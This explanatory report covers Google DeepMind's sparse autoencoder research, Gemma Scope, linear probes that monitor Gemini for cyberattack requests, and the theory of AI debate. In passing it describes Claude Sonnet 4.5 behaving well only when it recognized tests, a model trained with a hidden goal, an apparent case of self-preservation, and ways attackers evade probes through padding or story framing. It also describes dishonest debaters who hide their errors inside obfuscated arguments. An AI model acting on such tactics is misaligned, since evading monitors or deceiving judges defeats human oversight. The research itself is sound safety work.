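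∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ), where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

Here πᵢ is the pre-activation of feature i, and pᵢ(θᵢ) measures how often πᵢ falls very close to the threshold θᵢ. Iᵢ is the reconstruction accuracy lost by dropping the feature in those borderline cases, and λ is the sparsity penalty avoided by dropping it. Training raises the threshold if Iᵢ is smaller than λ and lowers it if Iᵢ is larger.

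The team estimated this slope with a straight-through estimator, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but substitutes an invented slope when calculating the training corrections. When the pre-activation is within ε/2 of the threshold, the invented slope is −1/ε for the on/off step and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU. Otherwise, it is zero for both. The team proved that averaging the resulting corrections over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope.

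They set ε to 0.001. With a threshold of 0.5, the window runs from 0.4995 to 0.5005, so the three pre-activations in the example don't affect the threshold, but one of 0.5002 would. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because fewer cases fall inside it, and a wider window makes the estimate more biased. The penalty affects only the thresholds, so the rest of the SAE trains only for accurate reconstruction.

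### How much the designs improved reconstruction

The team tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they trained SAEs on the outputs of a layer's two main components (attention and MLP) and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. To offset the extra compute needed to train Gated SAEs, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more features.

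The team measured accuracy by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model became at predicting text. The resulting score, "loss recovered", is 100% if the predictions don't get worse and 0% if they are as bad as when the activations are all set to zero.

At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a standard SAE recovered 97.15% with an average of 27.8 active features, while a Gated SAE recovered 97.14% with 12.3. Results varied elsewhere, but the team says Gated SAEs need about half as many active features for similar accuracy. Gated SAEs were better at every site tested in Pythia and at all but one of the MLP and residual sites in Gemma.

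Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, objected on the forum to the 97% figure. He argued that setting activations to zero, the baseline for comparison, wrecks a model completely, so even a poor substitute scores well. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Neel Nanda, who leads the team's interpretability work, agreed that the measure was "pretty sketchy" but thought this didn't matter for comparing two kinds of SAE.

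The raw losses show that both points are right. Gemma's normal loss at this site is 2.54. The standard SAE raised it to 3.03, so the probability the model gives to the correct next word fragment falls by about 38% (geometric average), which is a large drop for an SAE that recovers 97%. A Gated SAE with about the same number of active features (28.0) raised the loss only to 2.79, roughly half the increase.

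Some of the largest gains were over standard SAEs that had largely failed to train. At layer 27 of Gemma's residual stream, the Gated SAEs recovered 82 to 90% and the standard ones at most 62%, but no more than about 3% of the standard SAEs' features were ever active. The comparison at layer 20 is fairer, since 88% of the standard SAE's features were active there.

The Gated SAEs also got rid of shrinkage. The team's measure of shrinkage is 1 when an SAE's reconstructions are the right size. It was 0.88 for the standard SAE at layer 20 and as low as 0.72 for some attention outputs, but close to 1 for nearly all the Gated SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found a mistake in the formula for this measure soon after publication. The team corrected it, and the redrawn graph looked much the same.

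The team tested JumpReLU SAEs against stronger competitors, Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs. TopK is an OpenAI design that keeps only the K largest pre-activations. All the SAEs had 131,072 features and were trained on activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, collected over 8 billion word fragments. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently damaged the model's predictions less than the Gated SAEs did, and they were at least as good as the TopK SAEs and often slightly better. They were also more efficient to train than either.

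JumpReLU SAEs share one drawback with TopK SAEs when compared with Gated SAEs. A few of their features are active on more than 10% of all word fragments, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of the 131,072 features are like this, or at most about 79. But 79 features that are each active 10% of the time would supply about eight active features for an average word fragment. All the SAEs in this comparison had fewer than 100 features active at once, so these features could make up a noticeable part of the description.

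### The blinded interpretability studies

More accurate SAEs would be of little use if people found their features harder to understand. For both papers, raters looked at randomly chosen features and the texts that activated them, without knowing which design each feature came from.

In the Gated study, five raters judged whether 150 features from Pythia were interpretable, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The team scored their answers of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as 2, 1 and 0. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher than standard features on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The team concluded that Gated features were at least comparable and might be better. The advantage came mostly from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. In the residual stream, Gated features scored very slightly lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

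The JumpReLU study covered 81 SAEs, 27 of each design. Five raters each judged whether one feature from every SAE was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one thing. The 405 ratings were similar across the three designs.

The team also had Gemini Flash, a smaller Gemini model, write an explanation of each feature and then use that explanation to predict how active the feature would be on each word fragment. JumpReLU features scored slightly higher than Gated ones. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though still above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the test was easier than one using new texts.

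Shah and colleagues summarize the two blinded studies as "showing no degradation". That is fair for Gated SAEs, because the confidence interval leaves little room for an overall loss of interpretability. The evidence for JumpReLU is weaker. Each design got 135 ratings, and if about half were "Yes", two equally good designs could differ by some 12 percentage points by chance. A modest drop in interpretability could therefore have gone undetected, though a large one would have shown up.

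### Whether the improvement was substantial

Gated SAEs improved substantially on the standard method of early 2024, halving the number of active features. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* was accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Shah and colleagues say the paper was the first public work they know of to scale SAEs to models with over a billion parameters and evaluate them rigorously.

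The word is too strong for JumpReLU SAEs on their own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called them "a mild improvement" over existing methods, and the team's forum announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, described them as "(narrowly)" the state of the art. By then TopK had closed most of the gap, so the post credits the second paper with some of what the first achieved.

Researchers still use JumpReLU SAEs, however. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used those from Gemma Scope 2, Google's later public collection, to track how further training changes a model. Anthropic has developed its own method for training JumpReLU SAEs. According to the forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, SAEs trained this way on artificial data tend to settle on the correct number of active features.

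### Whether the features are the model's own

The team wanted accurate reconstructions, but they also hoped that the directions in an SAE's dictionary would be the ones the model itself uses. A better Pareto frontier doesn't establish that they are.

To illustrate the problem, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical SAE with infinitely many features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each. It would get the best possible score but explain nothing, because it would only be a list of everything the model had ever computed.

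Real SAEs have a milder version of this fault. Suppose a model has separate features for "mammal" and "pig", and a text about pigs activates both. An SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig, including everything about mammals" and "mammal, except pigs". The reconstruction is just as good, but the pressure for fewer active features has made the dictionary worse, because the SAE no longer has a feature for mammals in general. Karvonen and colleagues describe how such absorption can leave a feature for words starting with S that works 95% of the time but otherwise fails for no apparent reason.

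The team knew that the most accurate reconstruction wasn't necessarily the best one. In an appendix to the Gated paper, they replaced the encoder with a slower search algorithm that finds better combinations of features, but only for comparison. A model computes each layer in a few simple steps, so it probably can't use features that take a long search to find. A simple encoder may therefore be more likely to find the features the model does use. The team regarded this argument as unproven, and noted that they hadn't tested whether the features were causally meaningful steps in the model's computation.

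In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the true features. They created artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs, all set to the correct number of active features, each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK found 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU and the other two designs found only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

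This is the clearest evidence that SAEs with equal reconstruction at equal sparsity can differ greatly in what they have found. It is weaker evidence about how JumpReLU SAEs do on real models, because packing 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions creates a lot of interference, and nobody knows whether real features are arranged like that. The task was still possible, though. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, one of the other designs, found 3 out of 3,200.

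Researchers have responded by measuring other properties of SAEs. SAEBench, which Nanda and another author of both the team's papers helped write, has eight measures, including whether single features match known concepts and whether changing one fact leaves others unchanged. The SAEBench paper calls the sparsity-accuracy curve "necessary but not sufficient". Matryoshka SAEs, a later design, did slightly worse on that curve but much better at keeping concepts separate. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found SAEs that preserved a model's predictions about equally well but differed considerably on several SAEBench measures.

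These other measures have problems too, because partly random SAEs score nearly as well on them as fully trained ones, or slightly better. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for matching known concepts. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for editing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

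Each of the partly random SAEs still learned something, so the result doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. In one version, the feature directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. The team's fully random SAE had done much worse. The result does show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, even on the editing test, which comes closest to checking cause and effect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore audits six of the SAEBench measures against an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. It warns that if the measures are unreliable, researchers may put their effort into changes that only look like improvements.

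## Gemma Scope and whether sparse autoencoders proved useful

A full set of SAEs for a modern model is expensive to train, so researchers outside the big AI companies could do little to settle whether SAEs find a model's own features. On 31 July 2024, three weeks before the post, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

### What the collection contains

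Most earlier SAEs covered either a tiny model or one layer of a larger one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models so that researchers could follow a computation through a whole model.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Places in each layer | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 | Attention, MLP and residual stream | 16,384 and 65,536 |
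| 9B | All 42 | Attention, MLP and residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 27B | 10, 22 and 34 | Residual stream | 131,072 |
| 9B, chat version | 9, 20 and 31 | Residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The first two rows alone come to (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs. A few layers have extra SAEs, the largest with about a million features. The whole collection has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap.

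Gemma Scope includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a range of sizes partly because a bigger dictionary isn't clearly better. It reconstructs activations more accurately, but a general feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrow ones in a large SAE.

Training the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024). The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Few university groups could have paid for this, but anyone can download the SAEs and reuse them with attribution. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts a demo.

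Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the SAEs much as the team had in its earlier papers. SAEs on the residual stream degraded Gemma's predictions most, even where their reconstruction error was about the same as that of SAEs elsewhere in the model, probably because every later layer reads from that stream. For interpretability, they repeated the results of the JumpReLU study. They also warned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Their open problems include whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts and whether they can beat fair alternatives at tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The team did not yet know whether SAEs were very useful, and released Gemma Scope partly to find out.

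### Who used it

Shah and colleagues thought Gemma 2 was small enough for academics to work with and large enough to behave in interesting ways. They hoped Gemma Scope would make Gemma 2 the standard choice for interpretability research outside the company, and that this research would become more ambitious.

The first hope largely came true, at least for work with SAEs. More than two years after the release, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still compared new SAEs with the original collection on 113 classification tasks. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) chose the successor, Gemma Scope 2, to "audit the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used Gemma Scope in its teaching material. Gemma has competitors, since similar collections now exist for Meta's Llama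 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

There is less evidence of more ambitious research. Much of the outside work examines the SAEs themselves. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one of Gemma Scope's middle-layer SAEs leaves 21% of the variation in activations unexplained overall, and 26% on content alone. Such checks are valuable, but the team had hoped people would use the SAEs to learn about language models, as Chopra did when studying what fine-tuning changes.

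### Good scores and useful tools

An SAE may reconstruct activations faithfully and have features that people find easy to interpret, yet be no better than simpler tools at any practical task. In August 2024 the team had evidence of faithful reconstruction and interpretable features, but hardly any of usefulness. Korznikov and colleagues later found with artificial data that faithful reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

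Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, so the resulting networks had learned nothing. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random networks and had another language model explain 100 features from each SAE. To score an explanation, they asked the language model whether highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

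Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the largest model, the AUROC values for the trained and random networks overlapped. The values fell to near 0.5 only in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared.

A random network can score well because it still responds to particular words, and a feature that is active on only one word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to one word fragment or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract concepts. The scores didn't reflect this difference in what the SAEs had found.

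A high automated score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has revealed anything the model learned. This applies less to small models, where the gap between trained and random networks was wider. The result also doesn't overturn the team's blinded studies, which included human raters and only compared SAE designs on the same trained model.

### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* on 26 March 2025, seven months after the post. They wanted to know whether SAEs could compete at a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to SAEs. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks.

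The standard tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers collect the model's activations x on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is high for the harmful prompts. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of SAE features instead of raw activations, and a sparse SAE probe uses only a few of those features.

The team expected linear probes to perform better on familiar kinds of prompts but thought sparse SAE probes might perform better on new kinds. A linear probe can use any quirk that happens to separate the training examples. If harmful intent consists of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few SAE features should be forced to use those concepts, which would still apply to new kinds of prompts.

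Smith and colleagues ran the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and used 3,850 prompts of a different kind for the final test. These included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

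Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The small part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce evidently mattered for recognizing harmful intent in new prompts.

SAEs did help the team notice a flaw in an early version of the test. One of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which also stopped the linear probe from relying on them, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

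### How much the result counts against SAEs

The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues said the result was disheartening but would not have led to this decision by itself. Other researchers had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to probe models, steer them or make them forget dangerous knowledge, and the few clear successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs a worthwhile tool, but they no longer expected them to transform interpretability and thought the field was probably investing too much in them.

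*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE probes on a much wider range of datasets and reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Nanda also worked on this project, so it is not fully independent of the team. Results on steering were mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that strengthening the features behind refusals made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at many ordinary tasks.

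Marks objected that the harmful-intent test provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary one. In Marks's view, the experiment refuted a general idea about classifiers that had never had strong arguments behind it. Smith and colleagues had largely conceded this point, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should produce better probes, since "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on who labels the examples.

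Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had missed the relevant concepts. His standard is fair, and the information lost in the reconstructions supports his view. Still, the linear probe scored 0.999, so the test could show SAEs failing, as it did, but left almost no room for them to do better. A harder task would have been more informative about when, if ever, SAEs have an advantage.

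### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs mostly value them for finding things that nobody thought to look for. SAEs don't need labeled examples, unlike linear probes, which can find only what researchers already know to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and that models sometimes plan ahead. In an auditing game at Anthropic, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped other groups find it.

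Simpler methods have matched some of these successes. Marks, who worked on the auditing game, noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well there. Rajamanoharan, who developed the JumpReLU design for the team, now compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups that are not guaranteed to be the true ones. He thinks SAEs could still suggest hypotheses about a model, but considers it unclear whether they do this better than methods that need no access to its internals.

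In December 2025 the team released another collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that SAE research remained a low priority but that the team hoped others would find the collection useful.

Some of the changes in Gemma Scope 2 address known weaknesses of earlier SAEs. Further training on chat conversations had improved the SAE probes in the harmful-intent test, and every Gemma Scope 2 SAE for a base model has a version trained further for the chat model. A penalty on features that are active too often, introduced alongside the team's negative results, removed many of the features that were hardest to interpret. The team also used a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part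 of a general one. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which approximate what a layer does to its input and so help researchers trace a computation step by step.

### The pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced that the interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a proxy task that researchers can try on current models and that has a clear measure of success. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

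The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognizing tests. When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, the misaligned behavior returned at a rate of about 8%. This method, called steering, is much simpler than training an SAE, and SAEs performed no better.

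In retrospect, Google DeepMind also saw "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE work. The team had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and the 2024 post listed improvement on this measure as its first interpretability achievement. But the team couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

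One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new strategy, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns against a muddled compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding, as the auditing game did, but accepts that people who optimize too hard for any such task will fit its quirks. The team doesn't say that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer models, although according to Wiblin, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of that project "probably dead".

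The history of SAEs supports the team's narrower point about measurement. After a year of improving reconstruction scores, the team was still unsure what SAEs were good for, and then a few practical tests changed its mind. But this is only one technique, and the argument about Newton concerns discoveries whose uses nobody could have tested for at the time.

Shah and Farquhar believe that the change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) offers some support for this, listing pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. But the team says that others had reached similar ideas before it did, so it is hard to know how many researchers changed direction because of the team.

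### Probes in Gemini

The most practical result of the new approach came from the disappointing test. Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well linear probes worked and suggested using them to monitor models with little compute. Less than a year later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that probes were helping to detect requests for cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini.

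Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running Gemini. A second language model that reads every request could double that cost, but a probe only does a small calculation on activations Gemini already computes.

The main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe gives each word fragment a score and averages the scores over the prompt. If 20 fragments of an attack score +10 each and 20 ordinary fragments score −1 each, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the prompt. If the attacker adds 960 more ordinary fragments, the average falls to −0.78 and the probe misses the attack. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million fragments, so an attacker has plenty of room to add them.

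Kramár and colleagues solved this by averaging over each stretch of ten fragments and using the highest average. In the example, that average is +10 however long the prompt is. Their probe also learns which fragments in each stretch to weight most. The table compares it with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify requests.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
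|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Older attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| New probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Attacks are rare, and even a false alarm rate of 0.7% would flag 7,000 of every million harmless requests. Taking the highest score can raise the false alarm rate, because a long prompt has more chances to contain something that looks suspicious by accident. One probe that used the highest-scoring single fragments flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts.

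The new probe was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but combining the two gave the best results. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

These error rates are much higher than might be expected from the near-perfect result of March 2025. Requests for cyberattacks closely resemble requests for legitimate security work, so they are harder to detect than the harmful prompts in the earlier test. The new probe also missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

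The team has also used its skills to investigate why models behave suspiciously, which Shah and Farquhar call model forensics. In one case they describe, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the team found that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior. The team has also built AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how a safety technique changed its behavior. The team's alignment researchers already use these agents.

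The probes deal with misuse, for which experts can write and label thousands of example attacks. Examples of a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal are much harder to collect. Marks argues that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where no data isolates the kind of thinking researchers want to detect. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people want to hear. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating the data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

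## Amplified oversight and the theory of debate

With amplified oversight, the team hopes to improve the judgments that developers train models on, and so prevent some of the problems it uses interpretability to look for in trained models. Shah and colleagues want each output to be judged almost as well as it would be by a person who knew all the AI's reasons for it, even if the AI is superhuman in many ways.

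If a coding model writes a million programs a day, monitoring them all requires an inexpensive check, like the probes in Gemini, which can work well if people already know what a bad program looks like. Amplified oversight is for programs that an expert can't evaluate no matter how long they try. A method that solved this problem might be far too expensive to run on every program, but developers could still use it in training. In their 2026 update, Shah and Farquhar describe the aim as enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives.

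### Why a weaker judge is the hard case

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can demonstrate them, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Others, such as steering a simulated robot through a backflip, are too hard for most people to demonstrate but easy to judge. Supervision is hard when a person can neither demonstrate the task nor judge the result, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Training then rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are, and a more capable AI is better at producing them.

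An obvious remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws. But the second AI might invent a flaw, and the judge might not be able to tell, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, and so on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed turning this exchange into a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, and developers train both to win.

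"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches something the judge can settle, instead of listing every consideration about Alaska and Bali. If both sides have chosen their best moves, that line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game to the end.

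Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The theory can only show under what conditions it would be true.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as a rough standard for what is practical. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems it could decide with help from perfect debaters.

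| Form of supervision | Condition for a "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | The judge says yes | P |
| One AI offers a solution | Some solution satisfies the judge | NP |
| One AI offers a solution and another objects | Some solution satisfies the judge whatever the objection | Σ₂P |
| The AIs alternate for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

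PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. Examples include playing a turn-limited version of Go perfectly and counting an enormous collection of objects one by one. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that always reaches the right answer when the debaters are perfect.

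Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can manage this. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two numbers must add up to seven, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's number | Her split | Half that Bob disputes |
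|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 15 is prime. The judge checks that number, finds that it isn't prime, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false number to dispute. Each round halves the range, so debating a count of the primes among all 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers of up to 400 bits would take only 400 rounds. The judge would still only need to do addition and check whether one number is prime.

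Bob's part is difficult because in every round he has to know which half Alice miscounted. For 400-bit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever complete. A perfect debater would know anyway, because it has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues said they meant the theorem as an analogy and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem showed that human supervision need not be what limits an AI. But developers will train imperfect debaters, and as Shah and colleagues point out, an optimal AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't help if the AIs that people actually train can't refute it.

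### Obfuscated arguments

Imperfect debaters are a problem partly because their limitations can give the dishonest side an advantage. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes one way this can happen. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that its argument contains a mistake that nobody can find.

Take a 600-digit number N, the product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that N isn't prime without revealing what its factors are, and there is no known fast method for finding them. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime, and argues as follows:

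1. If N were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root.
2. Alice divides the numbers in that range into 1,000 intervals.
3. She claims of each interval that it contains no factor of N.
4. Therefore N is prime.

Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but he would have to factor N to say which. If he chooses at random, he has a 99.9% chance of disputing a true claim and losing the debate. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and doesn't need to. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor.

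Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard, so failing to find a mistake in Alice's argument isn't evidence that the argument is correct. They worry more about less tidy subjects, because they saw the same tactic when people debated physics problems. As they describe it, the dishonest debater looks for a claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater might say, and has about an even chance of being true. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater has a collection of false but plausible claims from which almost anything follows.

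A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, since honest ones can be long too. Suppose an honest argument has 100 necessary steps and the judge can be 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The dishonest opponent only has to say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which is what the honest debater says when facing an obfuscated argument.

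Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by exploring small parts of it, but they concluded that this was too optimistic. An expert can often be rightly confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert relies on concepts and instincts from experience, and an argument that avoids them may be so long that even the expert couldn't find a mistake in it. In complexity-theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish little more than what a judge could check from a complete written proof.

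### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computing power as well as the judge's. "Doubly efficient" means that both do a manageable amount of work. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power, so a protocol that works under these rules doesn't depend on the two AIs being equally capable.

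Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question in a single step. When a debater consults the oracle, this represents the AI predicting what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a person actually answers, so only the judge's questions take human time. The black box matters because most famous results about checking a powerful computer's work require a precise mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for judging whether a contract clause is fair. Several of those results are also false for computations that use a black box. The researchers avoid this problem by having two debaters compete.

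Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob that it is no. A protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** If the answer is no, an honest Bob ensures that Alice convinces the judge with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. If human judgment always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocols achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

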